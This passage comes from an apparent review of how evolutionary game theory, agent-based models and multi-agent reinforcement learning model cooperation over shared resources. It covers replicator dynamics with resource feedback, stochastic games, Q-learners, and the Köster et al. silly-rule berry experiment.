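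The Q-learners and imitators differed in more than the source of their learning. The Q-learners could see whether cooperators or defectors were in the majority around them, and they took future rewards into account, while the imitators compared only payoffs. The Q-learners also all updated at once, but this probably didn't help them, since the threshold for imitators rose to about 4.80 when they updated simultaneously. Q-learners needed both a long memory and concern for the future, because those with a high learning rate or a low discount factor failed to cooperate. The result is therefore evidence for learning with these two features, rather than for trial and error in general.

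### Imitation and best response in a shared resource

In *Modeling human-coupled common pool resource systems with techniques in evolutionary game theory*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Farahbakhsh (2021) changed how people chose a strategy while keeping the resource, payoffs and network the same. In each simulation, 225 people harvested a renewable resource. Defectors took an equal share or more. Cooperators took less than an equal share and fined neighbours who defected, and the fines rose as the resource declined.

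At each time step, one randomly chosen person could switch strategy. Imitators copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had accumulated more than they had. Under best response, people calculated what the other strategy would earn in the next harvest and switched if that was more than they had earned on average so far.

Across four types of network, best response led to significantly more cooperators and a larger remaining stock than imitation did. The resource also survived more often under best response, but this difference was not statistically significant. Imitation produced much more inequality and left some people in debt, while no one went into debt under best response.

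The debt arises partly because people copy neighbours whose circumstances differ from their own. Suppose the stock has fallen to a tenth of its maximum and a defector harvests 1.4 times an equal share, as in the thesis's standard settings. If an equal share of a full stock is worth 1, a defector with no cooperating neighbours pays no fines and earns 0.14. A defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours loses 0.22, but would lose only 0.006 by cooperating. Under imitation, this second defector may still copy the first and keep losing money.

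Best response requires people to know what the other strategy would earn in the next harvest, which imitators don't know. People using best response also compare that figure with their own past average, whereas imitators compare their accumulated earnings with those of their neighbours. The thesis therefore shows that the update rule matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Best response also differs from reinforcement learning, because people calculate payoffs instead of learning them from experience. A later chapter uses reinforcement learning, but it also changes the payoffs and lets agents choose their own harvest, so its results aren't directly comparable.

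### A ceiling on cooperation among imitators

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) proved that average cooperation cannot exceed 50% in the long run under certain conditions. The result applies to rules that depend only on what people in the current population earn, including Fermi imitation. It assumes that every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and that people occasionally switch at random without favouring either strategy.

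If everyone earned the same, imitation would favour neither strategy and average cooperation would be exactly 50%. When defectors earn more, people are more likely to switch to defection and less likely to switch to cooperation, so average cooperation can only fall below 50%.

The ceiling applies even when cooperation benefits the person who cooperates. Suppose all five members of a population play one public goods game with a multiplier of 6. Each contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor, so everyone should contribute. But a defector still earns 1 more than any cooperator, so imitators copy the defector, although doing so lowers their own payoff by 0.2. Under the Fermi rule, changing the multiplier has no effect on cooperation, because everyone receives the same share and it cancels out of every payoff comparison.

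Foster and colleagues also studied people who compare their payoff with what they would have earned by choosing differently, as in the model by Couto and colleagues. With a strength of selection of 5 and no random switching, they would cooperate about 73% of the time in this example. Across many settings, cooperation exceeded 50% in 90% of cases where the multiplier was larger than the group size, and in none where it was smaller. When the multiplier is larger, contributing benefits the contributor, so there is no social dilemma. The result therefore doesn't show that this kind of comparison makes people overcome a dilemma, though it does show that imitators can miss a benefit to themselves.

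The theorem also shows that the equivalence between imitation and learning depends on population size. In a large population that plays in randomly drawn groups of five, some cooperators earn more than some defectors, so the ceiling does not apply. With a multiplier of 6, cooperators earn 0.2 more on average, and both imitators and Cross learners move towards full cooperation. In a single group of five, Cross learners still tend to cooperate more over time, but imitators copy defectors. The ceiling also need not apply on a grid, because clustered cooperators can earn more than defectors elsewhere.

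### How much information Q-learners need

More information does not necessarily help Q-learners cooperate. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, with the number of neighbours varied from 1 to 12. Each learner saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated and kept separate estimates for each possible number, so it distinguished two situations with one neighbour and 13 with twelve.

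Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours, though still modest. With one neighbour, the agents cooperated only when they explored. With twelve, they didn't settle on a stable policy and typically returned to defection after a single round of cooperation. Ku and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from too much information. However, adding neighbours also gave each agent more opponents, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more information from that of more opponents.

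In a repeat of the simulation on a network where a few players had many connections, cooperation peaked among players with four neighbours, and the best-connected players almost never cooperated. In imitation models, by contrast, the best-connected players usually cooperate and help sustain cooperation among the rest. The choice between imitation and reinforcement can therefore reverse a prediction about who cooperates, so researchers can test the two rules against data on individuals.

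### What the equivalence implies about individual learning

Evolutionary game theory can describe individual trial and error as well as imitation. A modeller can read the replicator equation as a description of one person who repeats actions that brought rewards, without assuming that anyone copies others. Related equations add exploration, forgetting and a changing environment.

The premise holds only in a weaker form. In its simplest form, the equation describes a learner that has no foresight, remembers nothing beyond its current habits and is unaffected by luck. These omissions can determine whether cooperation appears, as they did for the Q-learners on the grid. The equivalence also covers only how often a learner chooses each action, not improvement at carrying one out, which is what Hughes and colleagues mean by individual practice.

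## Representing space, time and a changing resource

The argument for learning agents rests partly on spatio-temporal complexity. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a single property, but a model can have some parts of it and lack others. Clean Up has five:

1. The resource responds to use. Pollution slows the regrowth of apples, and cleaning speeds it up again.
2. Location matters. A player in the orchard can't clean the river.
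3. Actions take several steps. To clean, a player has to walk to the river, face the pollution and use the tool, usually many times.
4. Players can act out of step with one another, so that one cleans while the others eat.
5. Each player sees only part of the world.

All three approaches can represent most of these parts, and they differ most on the third:

| Part | Evolutionary game theory | Theory-driven agent-based models | MARL |
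|---|---|---|---|
| Resource that responds to use | Yes, in games with environmental feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial layout | Grids and networks, usually with players who stay in place | Maps on which agents can move | Maps on which agents can move |
| Actions made of several steps | Rarely | The modeller writes the steps | Agents learn the steps |
| Acting out of step | Through memory of earlier rounds | Through the timing in the rules | Agents learn when to act |
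| Partial views | Players may not know the state of the resource | The modeller decides what agents perceive | Each agent receives its own observation |

The table shows what is possible, but many models include less. AgentEx has no map, and a subak in the Bali model adopts a whole year's planting schedule in one decision. Some of the learning models below have only two actions and no space.

### A resource inside the replicator equation

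Evolutionary game theory once usually left out the environment. In Harvard Gazette's *Studying games to understand the evolution of cooperation* (2018), Martin Nowak says researchers normally assumed that people play a game with the same payoffs again and again. But *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) had already connected the replicator equation to a changing resource.

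Their model has two variables. The share of cooperators is $x$, and the state of the resource is $n$, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Each has its own equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[\pi_C(x,n) - \pi_D(x,n)\right]$$

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \epsilon\, n(1-n)\left[\theta x - (1-x)\right]$$

The first equation is the replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the resource as well as on other people. In the second equation, cooperators restore the resource and defectors degrade it. The parameter $\theta$ sets how much a cooperator restores relative to how much a defector degrades, and $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the resource changes.

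The resource improves when $\theta x$ is greater than $1-x$, which means when

$$x > \frac{1}{1+\theta}$$

If $\theta$ is 2, a cooperator restores twice as much as a defector destroys, so the resource recovers whenever more than a third of people cooperate. If $\theta$ is 0.1, it recovers only when more than about 91% of people cooperate.

For the payoffs, take the numbers that Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, use in a related model. Two people meet, and each earns:

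| | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects | Full, other cooperates | Full, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

When the resource is full, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the resource is depleted, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In between, the payoffs change linearly with $n$, and the advantage of cooperating is $(1+x)(1-2n)$. Cooperating therefore gives a higher payoff whenever the resource is less than half full.

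With $\theta = 2$, the system goes round in a cycle:

1. The resource is less than half full and few people cooperate. Cooperating pays more, so cooperators increase, but the resource keeps declining until they make up a third of the population.
2. Above a third, the resource starts to recover.
3. Once it is more than half full, defecting pays more. Cooperators decline, but the resource continues to improve as long as they remain above a third.
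4. Below a third, the resource declines again until it is less than half full, and the cycle restarts.

With exactly these payoffs, the swings stay the same size forever, but small changes make them grow or shrink. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be what a person gains by cooperating with a cooperator and with a defector when the resource is depleted, and let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be what they gain by defecting against each when it is full. The swings grow if $a_0 b_1 > b_0 a_1$ and shrink if the inequality is reversed. In the table, both products equal 2. If mutual defection had a payoff of 2 instead of 1 when the resource is full, $a_0 b_1$ would be 4 and the swings would grow. If the payoff were 0.5, they would shrink and the system would settle down.

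The resource swings between nearly full and nearly empty, and with each cycle it gets closer to both extremes and stays near them longer. This is the "oscillating tragedy" in the title of Weitz and colleagues' paper. People in the model always switch towards the strategy with the higher current payoff. This restores the commons, but each recovery creates the incentive for the next collapse. Fixed payoffs can't produce this pattern.

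Neither $\epsilon$ nor $\theta$ appears in the condition for growing swings, so in this model a slower resource changes the timing of the cycles but doesn't prevent them. This result depends on the resource equation. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) cites later work in which a difference in speed between behaviour and the resource can itself cause lasting cycles.

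### Resources that renew themselves

In the model by Weitz and colleagues, the resource improves only if enough people cooperate, whereas a fish stock grows without anyone's help. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* uses fisheries as an example of two-way feedback. The size of the stock affects how well intensive fishing pays compared with lighter fishing, and the number of people who fish intensively affects the size of the stock. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, credit this work with extending the approach to resources that renew themselves, decay or have tipping points.

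Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource*, use a standard growth equation from ecology:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = r n\left(1 - \frac{n}{k}\right) - n\left[x e_L + (1-x) e_H\right]$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the resource, $k$ is the largest stock the environment can support, and $e_L$ and $e_H$ are the harvest rates of restrained and intensive users. If $r$ is below $e_L$, the resource collapses even if everyone is restrained. If $r$ is above $e_H$, it survives even if everyone harvests intensively, although the stock may be small. If $r$ is between $e_L$ and $e_H$, the resource's survival depends on how users behave.

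Suppose restrained users harvest at a rate of 0.1, intensive users harvest at 0.5, and the resource grows at 0.3. A nearly exhausted stock can recover only if more than half the users are restrained. If three quarters are restrained, the average harvest rate is 0.2 and the stock settles at a third of its maximum. If all users are restrained, the stock settles at two thirds of its maximum.

These equations include a fish stock and a feedback loop, and they use the same imitation mechanism as the simplest public goods game. Evolutionary game theory can therefore represent a changing resource, and the premise that it lacks an environment is out of date in that respect. Barfuss and colleagues describe growing interest in evolutionary models with dynamic environments and note that agents in these models typically still learn by copying others.

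### Games that change from round to round

Some resources change abruptly instead of gradually. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) combined evolution with stochastic games, also called Markov games. In a typical example, two players meet repeatedly in either a productive state or a degraded one. Mutual cooperation leads to the productive state, where cooperation yields more, and defection leads to the degraded one. A strategy can depend on the current state and on what both players did in the previous round.

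Hilbe and colleagues found that this feedback could greatly increase cooperation. Neither repeated play with a constant resource nor single encounters with a changing one had a comparable effect. A defector in this model may suffer from both the other player's retaliation and the deterioration of the resource.

Stochastic games can also represent players who do not know the state of the environment. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) compared such players with players who did know it in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. In some games, cooperation was possible only with precise information about the state, but in others it was most common when players had none. A fishery model that gives every fisher perfect knowledge of the stock could therefore overestimate or underestimate cooperation.

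Players who remember earlier rounds can take turns. For example, two players who start with different actions will keep alternating if each does the opposite of what they did last time. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, points out that in some repeated prisoner's dilemmas players do better by alternating than by always cooperating. But the model divides time into rounds in which both players choose at the same time, so neither can see the other leave the river halfway through a round and go to take over.

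### Grids, and patches of resource

Evolutionary game theorists have studied space longer than changing resources. In 1992, Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reviews later research on games in such populations.

In one version of the 1992 game, each player meets eight neighbours. Two cooperators who meet earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns $b > 1$, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player then copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. In a population that mixes freely, defectors always earn more than cooperators.

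Suppose a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a defector on the border has three and earns $3b$. If $b$ is 1.5, the defector earns 4.5, so it copies its cooperating neighbours and the block of cooperators grows. If $b$ is 1.8, the defector earns 5.4 and keeps its strategy. The cooperator also keeps its strategy, because the cooperators behind it earn 8, so the border doesn't move. Location alone can therefore protect cooperation, even when the players have no memory.

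These early grids have no resource, but later models give each place its own. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2025) places one player on each square of a 400 by 400 grid. Half of the resource available to a player comes from its own square and an eighth from each of the four neighbouring squares. Cooperators restore these five squares and defectors degrade them. Each player compares its payoff with what its other strategy would have earned, instead of imitating other players, and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to switch.

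Chen and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2 and varied how quickly the resource changed. In the slowest of three simulations, a square surrounded by defectors lost about 0.5% of the maximum stock per round, and cooperation and the resource kept rising and falling. When the loss was 1.6%, the cycles died out and lasting clusters of cooperators and defectors formed. At 4%, the clusters were smaller and the system settled sooner.

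Chen and colleagues also analysed a version without fixed neighbours. Its cycles disappeared too when the resource changed quickly enough, so clusters can't be the whole explanation, although Chen and colleagues did find that clusters made the system more stable. The difference between the two versions matters for a fishery manager because a model with a single well-mixed stock could predict repeated collapses where a model with local stocks predicts a steady state. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin, 2019) also models players interacting in space, and Chen and colleagues report that this changed which payoffs led to cycles.

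### What these models still leave out

With these extensions, evolutionary game theory can represent a fixed spatial layout and a resource that responds to use. It can also represent, in simplified form, agents that act at different times and see only part of their environment. It still usually lacks actions that agents must assemble from several steps. On Chen and colleagues' grid, for example, players never move, and cooperating is a single choice that always succeeds.

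A stochastic game can include states such as "standing in the orchard" and "standing by the river", with actions such as "step left", which is how MARL researchers define Clean Up. Such games are difficult for imitation models because these models need strategies to spread, and the number of possible strategies grows extremely fast with the number of situations a player can face. In a game with two states and memory of one round, a player can face eight situations and has two actions in each, which gives $2^8 = 256$ deterministic strategies. With ten situations and four actions, there are already more than a million, and Clean Up has far more than ten situations.

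A modeller can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which sequences of steps count as strategies, such as "walk to the river and clean for 50 steps". Modellers routinely do this in theory-driven agent-based models. Actions can then take time, and agents can cross a map and obstruct one another, but they can't form a sequence that the modeller didn't specify. The premise about environments is therefore strongest for behaviour made of many small steps, and much weaker for resources and space.

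### A commons with two states

Barfuss and four co-authors introduced a learning model much simpler than Clean Up in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), motivated by the risk of catastrophic climate change. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) describes the model's learning rule as a form of actor-critic learning similar to the replicator equation. The 2025 article by Barfuss and colleagues uses a two-agent version of the model.

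The commons is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, the agents play a public goods game in which each is better off defecting in the short term. Each defector adds 0.1 to the probability that the commons collapses at that step. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 per step until the commons recovers, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. A collapse therefore lasts 100 steps on average, and each agent loses about 500 in total.

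Agents discount this loss because most of it lies in the future. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the losses from a collapse that begins on the next step are worth $5\gamma/(1 - 0.99\gamma)$ now. One more defection raises the probability of collapse by 0.1, so its expected cost is a tenth of that amount:

| Discount factor | Expected cost of one more defection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 |
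| 0.85 | 2.7 |
| No discounting | 50 |

These figures leave out the ordinary rewards that agents miss while the commons is degraded, but they show how strongly impatience hides the damage.

Barfuss and colleagues ran the learning equations from 250 random starting points for each discount factor. Both agents always ended up defecting when the discount factor was below about 0.7 and cooperating when it was above about 0.85. Between these values, the outcome depended on how cooperative the agents were at the start.

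The starting point matters because restraint is more effective when the partner also cooperates. An agent that cooperates with a partner that always cooperates prevents collapse completely. If the partner always defects, the commons collapses after about ten steps on average when the agent cooperates and about five when it defects, so restraint only delays collapse briefly while still lowering the agent's immediate payoff at every step.

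Agents' behavior can also depend on past conditions. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during a simulation, defecting agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until it fell to about 0.7. At 0.75, the same agents in the same commons could therefore be defecting or cooperating, depending on whether the discount factor had been rising or falling. If real users behaved like this, a policy strong enough to preserve cooperation could be too weak to restore it after a collapse.

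Learning also slowed near these transitions. At a discount factor of about 0.75, it took roughly ten times as long as at high discount factors. Two simulations with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled after about 180 steps, stayed nearly constant for over 200 more steps, and then reached opposite outcomes.

Of the five parts, this commons has only one, a resource that responds to use. It has no space, each action is a single choice, and both agents act at once and see the state perfectly. Although it is a learning model, it is much closer to the stochastic games of Hilbe and colleagues than to Clean Up.

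### How much foresight cooperation requires

Researchers have since extended this approach from pairs of learners to groups on networks. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the discount factor at which cooperation becomes stable under several mechanisms. In their two-state game, cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b_A$ in a productive state or $b_B$ in a degraded one. The next state is productive if both players cooperate and degraded otherwise.

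Suppose both players always cooperate and one considers defecting once. The player saves $c$ now. In the next round the state is degraded, so the player receives $b_B$ instead of $b_A$, and after that everything returns to normal. Defecting is therefore a mistake if

$$\gamma (b_A - b_B) > c$$

With $c = 1$, $b_A = 5$ and $b_B = 2$, cooperation is stable for discount factors above one third. The other mechanisms require similar amounts of foresight when a player gives a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1:

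| Why cooperation can be stable | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|
| The same two players meet again, and each cooperates only if both did the same thing last time | 0.25 |
| Players cooperate only with those in good standing, and can see a reputation 90% of the time | 0.22 |
| Defection degrades the resource | 0.33 |

In the last case, players cooperate unconditionally. This is never stable with a constant resource, because others can exploit unconditional cooperators without consequences. Here, defection damages the resource enough to make defecting unprofitable, so nobody needs to retaliate or keep track of reputations.

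Group size weakens this effect. In a public goods game with $k$ players, Geng and colleagues let the multiplier be $r_A$ in the productive state and $r_B$ in the degraded one, and set the probability of degradation equal to the fraction of defectors. Recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is then stable if

$$k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B)$$

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.999, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so only groups of four or fewer can sustain cooperation. In a larger group, a defector keeps more of the money saved by not contributing and is less likely to cause degradation.

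These conditions show where cooperation is stable but not whether learners will reach it. In the simulations, agents began by defecting, which can also be stable. They escaped defection because each update used a limited sample of experience (64 interactions in most experiments), so chance variation sometimes made cooperation look better. In a separate coordination game, smaller samples led to faster escapes. The learning equations average out this variation, so they don't show these escapes.

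### Exploration as a way out of defection

A learner can also escape by deliberately trying other actions. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learners that receive a bonus for varying their choices. In the game's prosperous state, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 4, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Any defection leads to a degraded state with no rewards, which lasts 20 steps on average.

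With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 on the bonus, learners learned to cooperate from only about half of the possible starting policies. Raising the weight to 1.5 removed the trap, and they reached cooperation from every starting policy that gave each action some chance. At higher weights, such as 3 and 5.5, the push towards varied choices also began to undermine cooperation.

Exploration makes a learner less committed to defection, so it cooperates more often. This keeps the commons prosperous for longer, which in turn makes cooperation more valuable. But if the learners gave little weight to future rewards, exploration would not make restraint worthwhile.

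The result may not carry over to games such as Clean Up. Geng and colleagues point out that cooperation there requires a coordinated series of actions, which more randomness in individual steps may disrupt instead of helping agents discover. An agent acting at random cooperates half the time when cooperation is one of two choices, but if cooperation required one exact sequence of five steps, with eight possible actions at each step, the agent would succeed on average once in 32,768 attempts.

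### Q-learners with a shared resource

Wang and colleagues combine the resource equation of Weitz and colleagues with Q-learning. In their simulations, typically with 1,000 agents, each agent plays with its neighbours on a network and keeps one estimate of the value of cooperating and another of defecting. The agents don't observe the resource, which affects them only through their rewards.

With the payoffs from the worked example above, the replicator equation produces endless cycles. With Q-learners, cooperation and resource levels also swung at first, but then settled at intermediate values unless the resource changed very quickly, probably because these learners keep exploring, which dampens the swings.

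Wang and colleagues then reversed the payoffs, so that cooperation paid more when the resource was full and defection paid more when it was depleted. These payoffs reinforce the starting conditions. Populations that began with little cooperation and a low resource ended in collapse, even when $\theta$ was 2 and recovery required only a third of agents to cooperate. Populations with a better start reached high cooperation and a full resource.

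The speed at which the resource changes could also decide the outcome. Suppose the resource is half full, 20% of agents cooperate and $\theta$ is 2. At the fastest setting, the first update would remove twice the remaining stock, so the resource would fall to zero at once. At the slowest setting, it would remove only 1% of the maximum. With the original payoffs, agents facing the fastest resource eventually learned to cooperate, but the resource had already reached zero, and the equation does not let it recover from there. With the reversed payoffs, populations that started with low cooperation ended in collapse at the three fastest speeds and recovered at the slowest.

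This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that a faster resource made the system more stable, because their resource changes much more slowly. Even in their fastest example, it loses 4% per round, which is close to the slowest setting here, in which defectors can remove at most 2.5%. Squares on their grid can also recover from zero. A statement such as "fast resources stabilise cooperation" therefore has little meaning unless we also know how long agents need to adapt and whether the resource can recover after a collapse.

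### Whether more realism brings more understanding

A more realistic model isn't necessarily more informative. The two-state commons has only two agents with two actions, yet it produces tipping points and dependence on history. Because it is small, researchers can check every region of starting behaviour and see why the outcome changes. A simulation with a map, pollution and moving players could show the same sudden collapse without revealing which feature caused it. Barfuss and colleagues accept that large MARL simulations on their own don't give reliable analytical insight into how cooperation emerges.

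They expect large MARL systems to show the same phenomena as their small model, but say that researchers still need to study systematically when this happens. Until then, a precise threshold such as 0.85 describes the two-state commons, not a fishery. The small model is clear because it leaves things out, and it can't be used to test whether they would have changed the result.

The best reason to include more detail in a model is that fishers' own rules are mostly about where and when to fish. This justifies adding the places and seasons those rules refer to, but not simulating fishers' every movement.

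How much detail a model needs depends on the question. A modeller can write the Alanya rotation into the agents' rules to test whether it reduces conflict. But testing whether fishers could arrive at such a rotation without anyone proposing it requires agents that can build it from daily choices about where to go. Learning agents have an advantage here, provided they can learn the necessary sequence of choices in practice.

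## Representing individual practice

Individual practice, or improvement through an agent's own repeated attempts, is the second property in Hughes and colleagues' argument for MARL. It covers three kinds of learning, which a model can include separately:

- **Learning which strategy pays.** A fisher tries two sites over a season and finds that one yields more.
- **Acquiring the skill to carry out a strategy.** A fisher who already knows the better site gets faster at setting a net there.
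- **Rehearsing a social role.** A fisher who challenges people for taking someone else's spot gets better at noticing them and confronting them, which gives others more reason to respect the rule.

In Clean Up, a player's aim can determine whether the river gets cleaner, even when strategy and effort stay the same. Under the artificial agents' settings, about one unit of pollution appears every two steps. Suppose a player fires at the pollution at every step and each hit removes one unit. The river gets dirtier if a quarter of the shots hit and cleaner if three quarters do.

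A model can improve this player's aim in several ways, but not all of them are practice:

| Process | What happens to the player's aim | Is it practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The player takes over a better cleaner's behaviour, including the aim | No, because someone else made the attempts |
| Inherited change | Players with better aim leave more offspring, so the average improves | No, because no individual improves |
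| Programmed adjustment | The modeller's code raises the hit rate by one percentage point after every shot | Only in appearance, because a player firing at dry land would improve just as fast |
| Practice | Hits and misses have different consequences, and the player changes how it aims because of them | Yes |

Copying is rarely this complete in real life. Watching a good cleaner may persuade someone to clean, but they still have to learn to aim. A modeller with data on how fast people improve can reasonably program in an adjustment as a shortcut, but it can't explain why people improve or show what else they might learn.

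### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) is the main demonstration that practice can matter to a whole group. Köster and colleagues asked why societies enforce so many rules with no obvious benefit, such as rules about clothing or harmless foods. Their answer is that enforcing pointless rules gives people practice, which helps them enforce the rules that matter.

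Eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when every further berry becomes worth 1 point instead of 4. Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

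1. **No rules.** Agents must discover the poison for themselves, and punishing never pays.
2. **Important rule.** Eating a pink berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, but can't see this mark itself. Punishing a marked agent earns the punisher a net 15 points and removes the mark.
3. **Silly rule.** The taboo on pink berries remains, and a second taboo applies in the same way to a harmless berry.

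These payoffs give agents a reason to learn both enforcement and compliance. An agent that can't tell who is marked gains on average from firing only if its chance of hitting a marked agent is above 20/35, or about 57%. Once it recognises the mark, it can fire only at marked agents and gain from every hit. Being punished takes away almost nine times the reward from a berry, so eating a taboo berry lowers an agent's expected reward if the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%, even ignoring the poison.

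With no rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. This is a credit assignment problem, in which an agent has to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss. By the time the poison took effect, the agent had eaten many other berries. The training method may have made this harder, since the agents learned from stretches of 100 steps, and eating a pink berry and the berry's first effect always fell in different stretches.

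In both conditions with taboos, agents learned to avoid the poison, and the group eventually earned more than it did without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Groups with the silly rule did best for part of the training. The researchers trained 15 populations in each taboo condition for about a billion steps and divided training into ten equal periods. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than those in the other taboo condition in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

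### Why the extra taboo helped

The agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, because they lost points each time they did so. They then got better at punishing marked ones, so the number of successful punishments rose. They began to eat fewer taboo berries only after this, and punishments then declined because there were fewer violations.

The silly rule speeds up this sequence because enforcement skills transfer between rules. Chasing a marked agent and aiming the beam take the same skill whichever berry the agent ate, whereas agents must learn to recognise and avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo leads to more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at punishing. As punishment becomes faster and more reliable, agents more easily connect the penalty with the berry they have just eaten. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo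 berries in total than agents with one.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually. They took copies from different points in training, stopped them learning, and placed each in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. This is good evidence that the individual agents had changed, since no group was present to influence their behavior.

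The link between early punishment and later avoidance is less certain. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and not statistically significant, possibly because nearly all of these populations punished often.

The experiment also made it easy for enforcement to transfer. Both violations produced the same mark and the same reward for punishing, so an agent that had learned to enforce one taboo already knew how to enforce the other. Real rules differ more, and someone who is good at noticing a boat in the wrong place may be bad at noticing an undersized fish. The result shows that practice in enforcing one rule can help an agent enforce another when both require the same skill, but it doesn't show how often real rules require the same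 skill.

The modellers also supplied the taboos and the reward for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that when there are more violations to punish, agents learn faster that punishing is rewarded, not that punishment would evolve.

### Learning which rules exist

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives agents access to every act of punishment in the group, and each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. Norms emerge that the modellers did not choose, which removes one of the assumptions behind the berry experiment. However, the agents' motivation to punish as the group does is still built in rather than acquired through practice.

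Agents can also learn rules much faster by reasoning about what they see. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a newcomer watched three experienced agents and updated its belief in each of a set of possible rules. It learned most of their rules within 300 steps, whereas agents without such reasoning had needed millions. But when the others found a rule hard to follow, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river, the newcomer often concluded that the rule did not exist, because it couldn't distinguish unwillingness from lack of skill.

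Language models make a related mistake, inferring norms that don't exist. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether they could infer a norm by interacting with others. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 listed at the end, 43% were spurious, many of them for areas that had no special rules. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly correct. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 deliberately silly norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A model can't have learned these from its training text, so to follow them it must learn them from the community.

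It is unclear whether people learn enforcement mainly by doing it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* says it is unknown how people adapt to a new society's rules of enforcement, and proposes that they may learn by watching others punish. If they do, extra rules could still help by giving them more punishments to watch, but they would be learning from others rather than through individual practice.

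### The easiest solution to learn

Practice may also influence which solution a group adopts when several would work. In game theory, a focal point is a solution that people choose because it stands out. In Thomas Schelling's example, people had to meet in New York City without arranging a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) points out that the participants were Yale students, who would normally have arrived at Grand Central by train. Which solution stands out can therefore depend on experience.

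Hughes and colleagues propose that for learning agents, the focal point is the solution that is easiest to learn. They use this to explain why both people and artificial agents took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories.

When a cleaner leaves the river, pollution soon rises and apples become scarcer unless someone else goes to clean. An agent in the orchard sees this sequence repeatedly, so it can learn to take turns by using it as a reliable signal that its own turn has come.

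To learn the value of territories, agents would first have to keep to separate stretches of the river by chance. Early in training they move at random, so they seldom stay in a small area. If each agent had a one-in-ten chance of staying in its own stretch long enough for the benefit to appear, all five would do so at the same time only once in 100,000 attempts. People don't begin by moving at random, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that video games have taught them to explore the whole map, so they may also miss the territorial solution.

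This explanation is plausible, but Hughes and colleagues proposed it to account for a result they already had. A stronger test would measure how long agents take to learn each solution separately, then predict which one a new group will choose. The group's choice would also depend on what its agents can do. Perolat and colleagues' agents did learn to hold territories when they could remove rivals with a beam. Hertz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could talk but not punish divided the space into regions of equal size. Talking lets people agree on a solution that they would be very unlikely to discover by wandering.

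### Bright berries in Allelopathic Harvest

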